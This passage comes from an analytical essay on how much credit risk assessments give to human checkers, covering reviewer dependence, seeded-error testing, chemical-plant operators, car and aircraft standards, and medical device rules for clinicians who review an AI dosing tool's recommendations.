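| High | $(1 + k)/2$ | 0.55 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

All five have the form $a + (1 - a)k$, where the degree of dependence $a$ is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The result is never lower than $a$. At high dependence ($a = 1/2$), even a second reviewer who would miss nothing when working alone would miss half of what the first one missed.

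Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise a higher level if the two tasks are close together in time and place, or if the two people have similar training and status. For several people checking the same routine work, they assume high dependence and give no credit beyond the second checker. In one experiment they cite, experienced electronics inspectors found 45% of the defects in a first inspection and about another 15% in each of the next two. The second inspection found only about a quarter of the remaining defects.

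The formulas make the values of $a$ look much more certain than they are. Yang and Park point out that the values never had a documented technical basis, though analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. When Yang and Park estimated $a$ for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator, they got values from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate came from only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and each pair was two successive actions by one operator, not one person checking another. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since developed a method that models how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

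Even a formal second check can be worthless. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the assembler apply it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the figure, and the assembler watched the inspector instead of the meter until the inspector said to stop. An analyst who made the usual assumption that the inspector would miss one error in ten would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

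Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, recommend that an independent checker work at a different time and place and use different sources of information. They note that safety cases sometimes claim credit for human checks with little evidence that they work. At a British nuclear site, they found that two-person checks had become superficial and that some staff relied on someone else to spot errors.

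That kind of reliance can cancel the benefit of the second person. Suppose the first reviewer relaxes and starts missing 20% of errors instead of 10%. With high dependence, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, slightly worse than the 10% the first reviewer would miss working alone. Swain and Guttmann considered this objection and knew of no such case in the work they studied, so it is probably uncommon, at least in nuclear plants.

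Separating the reviewers doesn't guarantee independence, because some errors are hard for everybody. For example, nine in ten harmful doses might look obviously wrong, so that every clinician stops them, while the tenth looks normal because the kidney results are missing from the record. One clinician would then have a miss rate of 0.1, and the combined miss rate of two or even ten clinicians in separate buildings would also be 0.1.

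The same thing can happen if the reviewers are AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when several reviewers work together.

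### Seeing the AI's answer first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view is in much the same position as the second checker. When the AI is wrong, its answer may influence the person who is supposed to catch the error. Swain and Guttmann observed that a human checker who believes a human operator is reliable will often miss an error in plain view.

Suppose a clinician would independently get the dose wrong in 10% of the cases where the tool is wrong. If the tool's answer had no influence on the clinician, who rejected any dose that differed from their own, they would miss at most 10% of the tool's errors. At THERP's moderate level of dependence, the miss rate would be 23%, and at its high level, 55%. The risk reduction factor would fall from 10 to 4.4 at moderate dependence and 1.8 at high dependence. THERP's levels weren't designed for AI, so these figures show only how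 sensitive the result is to dependence.

It is better to measure the dependence. Swain and Guttmann themselves preferred real data to their model. A hospital could give clinicians the same difficult cases with and without the tool's wrong answer. If they got 10% wrong without it and accepted 40% of the wrong answers when they saw them, the degree of dependence would be

$$a = \frac{0.4 - 0.1}{1 - 0.1} \approx 0.33$$

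which lies between moderate and high.

To reduce the dependence, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. This takes longer. If it doubled the time per output, a team already short of hours would review half as many outputs, so the method probably makes most sense for a small number of high-stakes decisions.

### How many seeded errors a claim needs

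If a reviewer's true miss rate is $p$, the chance of stopping all of the $n$ known errors in a seeded test is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough errors that a reviewer with a miss rate of $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1 - p)^n \le 0.05$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer's miss rate is below 0.1 takes 29 seeded errors with no misses, and showing that it is below 0.01 takes 299. The rule of three gives almost the same numbers. It says that after $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

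If the plan allows one miss, showing a miss rate below 0.1 takes 46 seeded errors instead of 29. If it allows two, it takes 61. Good reviewers will often fail the shorter test, since someone with a true miss rate of 0.05, half the permitted rate, has only about a 23% chance of stopping all 29 errors. But if the hospital repeats the test until its clinicians pass, the 95% figure no longer holds.

The test should also match the claim. If the tester hands each error directly to a clinician, the test measures only detection. To measure coverage and intervention as well, the tester has to put the errors in the normal queue, and should count an error as stopped only if the clinician acts soon enough to have protected a real patient.

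Testing the three steps separately and multiplying the cautious limits gives a result that is more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this problem with the rule of three. Comparing the limits can also mislead. If a software limit passes 1,000 tests and a clinician passes 29, the upper limits on their failure rates are about 0.003 and 0.1, but the difference comes entirely from the number of tests.

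Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with what people already know. They say it is "better to be candid than conservative". A Bayesian estimate makes sense if the hospital has good earlier data on its clinicians. Without such data, the starting assumption matters a lot. After 29 errors and no misses, two common "neutral" assumptions give average miss rates of 3.2% and 1.7%.

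All these calculations assume that the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose clinicians catch 95% of blatant errors and 50% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show a miss rate of about 0.28 and a risk reduction factor of 3.6. If nine in ten of the tool's real errors are subtle, the true factor is only 2.2. A larger test with the same mix would still give a factor of about 3.6, and the hospital would be more confident in it.

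AI reviewers, at least, do seem to miss more of the errors that are harder to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of different severity in scientific papers and found that almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors in the psychology papers compare with errors in real papers. Copying the tool's past mistakes would make a test more realistic, but it would leave out the mistakes nobody has found.

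Seeded errors should also be about as rare as real ones. According to Swain and Guttmann, industrial inspectors find a smaller share of defects when 1% or fewer of the items are defective. Putting 29 errors into 1,000 outputs would raise the harmful share from 0.5% to over 3%, and clinicians might start looking harder. Adding one error per 200 outputs would still double the error rate, and the hospital would need 5,800 outputs to seed 29 errors. At 10,000 outputs a month, seeding 299 would take about six months, and the tool and the people using it may well change in that time.

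## How chemical plants, cars and aircraft credit a person's response

Chemical plants have long relied on people to step in when equipment fails. Their engineers rarely measure how often an operator fails to respond to an alarm. They usually start from a standard miss rate of 0.1, then check whether the operator's circumstances justify it. Car and aircraft manufacturers make similar assumptions about drivers and pilots, which affect how rigorously they have to design the equipment.

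### The operator as a layer of protection

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. They estimate how often something could start the accident, then multiply by the miss rate of each safeguard. Suppose a valve sticks open once in ten years and would overfill a tank. The operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years:

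$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

As with two reviewers, the multiplication requires independence, so engineers give credit only to safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, explain when an operator's response qualifies. All three are consultants at the same process safety firm, and one of the methods they recommend is the firm's own. Their conditions, though, come largely from guidelines that an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, published in 2015:

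- The response is independent of whatever caused the upset and of the other layers. If the plant already counts its ordinary control system as a layer, an alarm that depends on the same system generally can't count as another.
- The operator has written instructions for that alarm. Everyone who might have to respond has had training, including those who cover for illness and holidays.
- The operator is physically able to do the job, such as closing a stiff valve, and has time to finish it.
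- The site runs drills, or validates the response in some other way, and keeps records that support the claimed miss rate.
- Someone audits all this, typically after a year and then every five years.

In one of the paper's examples, a plant draws liquid from several storage tanks, and the accident starts when an operator fails to switch away from a tank that is running low. The ordinary low-level alarm earns no credit, because the operator's failure to act on the level reading is part of the cause. A separate alarm with its own transmitter leaves more than an hour to switch tanks. It can earn credit only once the site has written a response guide and every operator practises the response every year.

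For the same reason, operators get no credit for correcting their own mistakes. Someone who opens the wrong valve because they are exhausted, ill or badly trained will probably still be in that state when the alarm sounds. This rule is stricter than the dependence formulas in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which leave some credit at every level short of complete dependence. It is a little unfair to operators, since alarms presumably do sometimes alert people to their own slips. But an analyst can't know in advance why an operator will make a mistake, so giving no credit is the cautious choice.

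### How long the operator has

Bridges and colleagues start from the process safety time, which is how long the operator has before the accident becomes unavoidable. They usually want the operator to need no more than half of that time. They also want the allowed response time to be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant.

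The operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, all within the time limit. The paper allows a fixed five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one. If the limit is 15 minutes and the operator takes one minute to notice the problem, ten to decide and five to close the valves, the total is 16 minutes and expert judgement can't justify any credit. If the plant relies on an operator's four-hourly rounds to detect the problem, noticing it could take four hours.

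Both allowances assume that the signal is unambiguous, someone is always near the alarm, and a troubleshooting guide is available. If the operator has to diagnose a novel fault, the paper excludes the response from LOPA.

### Four ways to validate the figure

Bridges and colleagues reject the belief, held by some organisations, that having a procedure and a training programme justifies claiming a miss rate of 0.1. They describe four kinds of validation, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic industry data, predictions from a model, and data from the site itself.

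A site relying on expert judgement can use 0.1 without further calculation if its experts agree that the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, doesn't depend on other people, and can see whether the action is working. These requirements are sensible, but a site could meet them all without ever watching anyone respond to the alarm. In that case, 0.1 is a convention supported only by the industry's general experience with similar alarms.

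The prediction method begins with an error rate of 0.0008, which the paper treats as the lowest achievable, and multiplies it by factors for fatigue, stress, poor displays and so on. Lack of practice also raises the rate. If an operator practises the response or performs it for real $n$ times a year, the multiplier is

$$\left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2$$

For an operator who practises once a year, this is about 27, which gives a miss rate of 0.022. Slight fatigue, which the paper considers normal in the industry, doubles the rate, and high stress doubles it again to 0.088, which still earns credit. If some of the labels are also unclear, the rate doubles to about 0.18 and the operator earns none. Practising every month would bring the rate down to 0.04. The formula can help a plant decide what to improve, though the paper doesn't show that the formula's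 predictions match real miss rates.

The paper reports site data from drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. In all 98 drills, which covered 12 alarms, the operator responded correctly and in time. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

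With no failures in 98 trials, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.03. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling observed error rates because a real emergency is more stressful than a drill, which would raise the limit to about 0.06, still below 0.1. But this estimate pools all the alarms. No alarm had more than 12 drills, and with 12 successes the upper limit is about 0.22. The companies thought pooling was reasonable because operators performed equally well on all the alarms.

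A more serious limitation is that the operator learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills didn't measure whether anyone would notice it, as the authors acknowledge. The drills are good evidence only that trained operators can carry out a known response.

Even a well-validated operator gets less credit than some simple hardware. A captive key, which stops a worker from moving one valve until another is in the right position, gets a risk reduction factor of 100 in the paper and costs $500 to $1,000.

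### Claiming more than a factor of ten

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates major industrial hazards in Britain. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020, any alarm that a plant credits with preventing a major accident needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary alarm. The standard that applies depends on how much risk reduction the plant claims for the alarm and the operator's response. If it claims a factor of up to 10, the main standard is BS EN 62682, which covers alarm systems. Above 10, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses together count as a safety instrumented system and come under BS EN 61511, the British edition of IEC 61511, which also covers automatic shutdown systems.

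EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, makes clear that the whole arrangement must have a miss rate below 0.1, operator included. It must also meet at least Safety Integrity Level 1, the lowest of four grades of reliability. An operator with a miss rate of 0.1 therefore can't be part of it. If the equipment fails one time in 100, the combined miss rate is

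$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.99) = 0.109$$

and even with perfect equipment it would be 0.1. To claim more than a factor of 10, the plant has to show that its operators do better than the usual figure.

HSE's older guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as an operator's typical miss rate in a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable, which requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring. It also repeats EEMUA's conditions for safety-related alarms. The operator's response should be "simple, obvious and invariant", the alarm should stay in view for as long as it is active, and the claimed operator workload and performance should be stated and verified.

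Industry methods also limit the credit given to operators. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, describe a Dow Chemical method for checking whether an operator's response can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10. The method can indicate that a higher factor might be possible, but justifying a factor of 100 is outside its scope. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to secure even the standard 90% success rate. For instance, someone may have disabled or suppressed the alarm, in which case the operator's skill is irrelevant.

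The 2020 guidance doesn't specify what miss rate to assign to an operator. A company that wants to claim a rate below 0.1 needs a way to estimate it.

### Estimating human error

Human reliability assessment estimates how often people will get a task wrong. In the HSE-funded *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009), Bell and Holroyd found 72 tools and related acronyms and judged 17 of them potentially useful for major hazards. One of the quickest and most widely used is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985.

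An analyst using HEART first picks one of nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability $P_0$. The analyst then goes through 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier $m$, and the analyst judges what share $a$ of its full effect applies. The estimated error probability is

$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \left[(m_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

Bell and Holroyd give an example in which a worker follows a procedure to restore a system to its original state, a task with a basic error probability of 0.003. The worker is somewhat inexperienced (a multiplier of 3, with 0.4 of its effect), has to use a technique opposite to the familiar one (a multiplier of 6, with its full effect), and misjudges the risk (a multiplier of 4, with 0.8 of its effect). These raise the error probability to 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4, or about 0.11.

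If this worker were an operator responding to an alarm, 0.11 would be slightly too high for LOPA credit. But if another analyst decided that the unfamiliar technique had only half its full effect, the estimate would fall to 0.064 and the operator would qualify. Both analysts would have done the arithmetic correctly. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors could reach very different figures for the same task.

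Some evidence supports these methods. In a study that Bell and Holroyd describe, 30 practitioners each assessed 30 tasks whose true error rates the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used HEART, ten used THERP (Swain and Guttmann's method) and ten used a third method, JHEDI. With each method, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values, and no method did better than the others. This suggests that practitioners can use the methods to distinguish error-prone tasks from reliable ones. The study gives weaker support for any particular figure, because estimates that were all a tenth of the true value would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

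*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared the methods' predictions with how crews performed in a nuclear control room simulator. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2020s), the comparison found both underestimates and overestimates, and the analysis depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience.

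The underlying data are also thin. To update the multipliers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because nothing new contradicted them. Williams was reviewing his own method, though the search criteria were strict. In the updated figures, unfamiliarity with a task can make an error about 17 times more likely, time pressure 11 times, distraction up to four times and boredom only about 1.4 times. Bell and Williams say there isn't enough data on jobs that feel meaningless, even as technology makes some work more boring.

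These methods are probably most useful for finding out what makes a task error-prone. They are poor grounds for claiming that a miss rate is just under 0.1, and worse grounds for claiming it is 0.01.

### Controllability in cars

Carmakers assess their vehicles' electronic systems under the international standard ISO 26262. For each hazard, they rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure, E0 to E4), and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

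*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the level, which is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For a potentially fatal hazard in an everyday driving situation (S3 and E4), everything then depends on the driver:

| Controllability | Description | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | None |
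| C1 | Simply controllable | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | D |

The standard's guidance links these classes to the share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the share for C2 as at least 90%. C1 implies a larger share and C3 a smaller one. The 90% resembles the process industry's miss rate of 0.1, but it is a share of people rather than of occasions. A driver who can usually avoid a crash might still be looking at a phone when the steering fails.

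Giving the driver more credit reduces what the standard requires of the machine, so carmakers have a reason to rate drivers optimistically. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that removing the driver raises the requirements on the automated system and on the older parts of the car it relies on, which increases costs. The ratings are also partly subjective. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that they vary between raters, and even for the same rater, and gives this as a reason to choose pessimistic ratings.

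In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) show how much hazard ratings depend on whether the driver is assumed to be paying attention. They assessed five hazards in cars with Level 2 automation, which steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road. Four of the hazards, including an unexpected loss of lane centering and a botched handover to the driver, rose from level B with an attentive driver to level D with an inattentive one. The fifth, excessive steering, was level D in both cases.

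Becker and colleagues included the inattentive driver because people were reportedly misusing these systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study they cite found that a distracted driver could start steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning. Others suggested that a driver's attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. Becker and colleagues reserve the attentive-driver rating for systems designed to keep the driver engaged, so a carmaker can't earn it with an instruction in the manual.

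At higher levels of automation, the driver may be unable to help at all, and both Becker and colleagues and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* then generally assign C3. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose assessing the car's own fallback instead, such as pulling over when the main system fails. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. The paper compares the fallback a carmaker claims from the design with the fallback that tests support in a given setting. A truck designed to stop on the shoulder may have nowhere to go if the shoulder is blocked. Under the proposal, any claim must state the test conditions, the definition of failure, the sample size and a cautious estimate of the success rate. These rules are meant for machines, but they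 would suit claims about human reviewers just as well.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

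The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, the aircraft can stall. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. MCAS responded to a high reading from either of two sensors by moving the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to use a pair of cutout switches and adjust the stabilizer by hand.

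The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, reviewed how Boeing had assessed this hazard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the system had to meet, and it depended on several assumptions about pilots:

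- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal flight controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately act to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer the way MCAS would without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. They didn't get the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off.

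Soon after the Lion Air plane took off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. MCAS then pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it. MCAS paused while the flaps were out, then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly for the last few.

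On the plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They countered MCAS several times before using the cutout switches, then turned the system back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and reached their destination. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but their plane remained out of balance and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

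None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. These accounts come from preliminary investigation reports, and three flights are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they do refute the assumption that pilots would promptly recognise the fault as a runaway stabilizer. The earlier Lion Air crew's success shows that a correct response was possible, but that doesn't mean crews will reliably find it in time.

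The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking all the possible alerts into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also recommended requiring the same of makers of other large passenger aircraft certified in the US, and telling foreign regulators about the problem. Two more recommendations were to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into the FAA's rules. The last two were to set design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require that such systems be installed.

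A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, had already found that manufacturers had no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB was still worried that validated methods were neither common nor required.

### Which conditions an AI reviewer could meet

A hospital that uses the AI dosing tool could meet several of the process industry's conditions. It can train every clinician who might approve a dose, including temporary staff. It can run drills with seeded errors, keep the results and have someone audit them. It can usually ensure that the clinician is independent of the original error too, but a clinician who typed in the wrong body weight shouldn't get credit for catching the resulting overdose.

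If no dose is given until a clinician approves it, the hospital can work out how long the dose can safely wait and check that clinicians have enough time for each one. A time limit is much harder to establish under live monitoring, because the time available depends on what the AI does next. In the Uber crash, the warning came later than any chemical plant would accept.

The plant operator's instructions link a particular alarm to a particular action. The clinician can always reject the tool's dose, but first has to work out whether anything is wrong and, if so, what the dose should be. When the tool makes a kind of mistake that nobody has seen before, this task is close to the novel diagnosis that Bridges and colleagues exclude from LOPA.

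The hardest condition to meet is a defined alarm. A harmful recommendation normally looks like all the others, so nothing alerts the clinician to it. In the drills at the three chemical companies, operators received a card naming the alarm that had gone off. The equivalent for a clinician would be a note marking the dose as dangerous. Those 98 successes therefore offer almost no support for giving a clinician the same miss rate of 0.1, because spotting the error is most of the clinician's job.

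The hospital could create an alarm by adding separate software that compares each dose with the patient's latest kidney results. It could then give clinicians written instructions for responding to the alarm and drill them on it. The software would need its own source of data, or the same outdated results could cause errors in both systems. The credit would cover only the errors the software flags. If it flagged 60% of harmful doses and clinicians stopped 90% of those, 46% of all harmful doses would still get through, apart from any that clinicians noticed without an alarm.

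## How medical device regulation treats the checking clinician

Software that recommends drug doses can count as a medical device. If it does, the manufacturer has to show that its risks are acceptable, and that argument usually includes the clinician who checks the output. Medical device rules don't supply a conventional figure for how often that clinician will miss an error, unlike the process industry, which has one for operators. Depending on the rule, the clinician's review can be a control that the manufacturer has to prove effective, an instruction in a manual, or a reason not to regulate the software as a device.

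### The order of controls in ISO 14971

Manufacturers generally manage these risks under ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces the risks to acceptable levels, and weighs what remains against the benefits of the device. ISO's *Medical devices*, an August 2025 draft of guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, restates the order in which the manufacturer has to consider controls:

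1. Inherently safe design and manufacture. The draft's examples include checks on the training data and entry fields that accept only realistic values.
2. Protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, such as alarms.
3. Information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users.

The order favours controls that depend less on what people do. If a dosing tool can't recommend more than a fixed maximum, the limit holds however tired the clinician is. An alarm works only if someone responds to it, and an instruction works only if someone reads, remembers and follows it.

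A clinician's review can fall at either of two levels in this order of priority. The draft lists "human oversight with intervention mechanisms" as a protective measure. That description is fair if the software withholds every drug order until a clinician approves it. If the manual only tells clinicians to check each dose, their review is information for safety, which has the lowest priority. The hypothetical hospital's tool combines the two. Software enforces the pause before the drug is given, but only training and instructions support the clinician's judgement during that pause.

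A review that combines a software block with a clinician's judgement is no more reliable than the judgement. If the software lets through one unapproved order in 10,000, and clinicians approve four in ten of the harmful doses they see, the review still misses about 40% of harmful doses. A manufacturer that lists the whole review as a protective measure because the approval screen is one makes the clinician's part look more dependable than it is.

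ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to verify separately that each control is in place and that it works. Training records and a working approval screen might satisfy the first requirement. If manufacturers took the second literally, a hazard table row that only names the clinician would never be enough.

It is less clear how they should verify it. The draft suggests usability evaluation, for example to check that an intervention feature is effective. But if the evaluator asks clinicians to reject a particular dose, the test shows only that they can find the button, a weakness it shares with the chemical companies' card drills.

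The draft acknowledges that the probability of harm can't always be estimated for machine learning, and recommends judging the risk by severity alone in those cases. A clinician who stops overdoses makes them less frequent but doesn't reduce the severity of those that get through. So a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of an overdose has no basis for counting the clinician's review as lowering the risk.

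### The dispute over Annex Z

For several years, the European edition of ISO 14971 appeared to bar manufacturers from counting instructions to users as a way of reducing risk. In November 2010, the European Commission formally objected to several standards that manufacturers used to show compliance with EU device law, including this one. EN ISO 14971:2012 kept the standard's requirements the same, but its revised Annexes Z listed seven ways in which the standard differed from the law. According to the seventh, manufacturers "shall not attribute additional risk reduction to the information given to the users".

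Read literally, this meant that a manufacturer had to rate the risk as if nobody would follow its instructions, however good they were. If a dosing tool's manual told clinicians to compare each dose with the patient's latest kidney results, the instruction would not lower the risk rating, even if a trial had shown that it prevented overdoses.

The notified bodies, which assess devices for the EU market, soon objected. In Team-NB's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), a working group of notified bodies and industry representatives distinguished information for safety from disclosure of residual risk. Information for safety consists of instructions to users on what to do or avoid to prevent a hazardous situation. Disclosure describes to users the danger that remains after the manufacturer has applied all its controls. The group concluded that information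 for safety could count as a control but disclosure could not.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, blames the dispute on lawyers who treated disclosure and information for safety as the same thing. In its example, a statement that electrical equipment carries a risk of shock may help someone decide whether to use it, but won't prevent the shock. An instruction to unplug the equipment before opening the case prevents the shock if the technician follows it. In the dosing tool's manual, "this tool may recommend excessive doses for patients with kidney disease" would be disclosure, while "reject the dose if the kidney results are more than a day old" would be information for safety.

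The working group included staff from manufacturers such as Philips and Siemens, so it had an interest in the outcome, and the Commission never formally accepted its paper. The distinction is still sound, because some instructions clearly prevent harm, and a rule that gives no credit for any of them would discourage manufacturers from finding out which ones do.

The annexes also required a manufacturer to keep adding controls, even after the risk had become acceptable, until further controls wouldn't improve safety. Team-NB took the more lenient view that a manufacturer could stop once it had justified calling the risk acceptable. Under that view, a manufacturer that overrated the clinician's checks could leave out a software limit that the literal rule would have required.

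The EU's Medical Device Regulation has since replaced the directives behind the dispute. The Johner Institute reads the regulation as containing no general ban on reducing risk through information. Manufacturers must tell users about residual risks and can't count that disclosure as a control, but instructions that tell users what to do count as one. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 keeps information for safety as the third type of control, together with training where appropriate.

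A manufacturer that is allowed to claim credit for safety information still has to work out how much to claim. Team-NB and the Johner Institute both expect manufacturers to show that this information is effective, and the Johner Institute says they usually do so with usability tests. The Annex Z lawyers were wrong to treat every instruction as worthless, but their suspicion was a reasonable starting point for an instruction that nobody has tested. US road safety researchers were similarly cautious about lane-centering systems, and did not assume that drivers were attentive just because the owner's manual told them to be.

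### Over-reliance on machine learning

An instruction to check the output is a particularly unreliable safeguard when the output is nearly always right. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, compares the problem to supervising a self-driving car. After 100,000 km without an accident, the driver may trust the car too much to take over in time.

Improving the tool could therefore make the review worse. Suppose a dosing tool recommends a harmful overdose once in 1,000 recommendations and clinicians miss a tenth of them, so that one recommendation in 10,000 leads to harm. The manufacturer then halves the tool's error rate. If the clinicians relax and start missing a fifth of the overdoses, the residual risk is exactly what it was before:

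$$\frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning now calls this hazard "overtrust". American and British standards bodies addressed it in guidance that AAMI, the American body, published in 2023 as TIR 34971. The British edition is BS/AAMI 34971. ISO built on that document for its technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026. BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* describes the British and European version, PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2.

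The specification supplements ISO 14971 without adding requirements to it. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the published text, describes the specification's most valuable part as a 15-row table of hazards and possible controls that includes overtrust. An annex also describes six levels of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. The 2025 draft warned that high autonomy can leave users less aware of what is happening and less able to intervene. In a February 2026 draft, ISO (2026) called human oversight "critical" for the safe use of devices that act with little or no input from the user, although these are the devices on which oversight is hardest to do well.

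NSF's main complaint is that the specification lists risks for manufacturers to consider but rarely includes guidance on how serious they are or how to measure them. A manufacturer can follow the guidance, list overtrust as a hazard and name training as the control, without estimating how many more errors clinicians miss after a year with the tool. The 2025 draft did suggest instructions for monitoring and maintaining users' skills, which would at least lead someone to check whether those skills decline.

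The specification also leaves out many of the newest products, because its scope, as ISO (2026) describes it, excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear, since language models are machine learning models under the specification's own definition and some devices use them as simple classifiers. ISO 14971 itself still covers such devices, but advice on overtrust would be especially useful for them because fluent explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing.

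### When review keeps software outside device regulation

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The agency explains its interpretation in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. The software has to meet four criteria:

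- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
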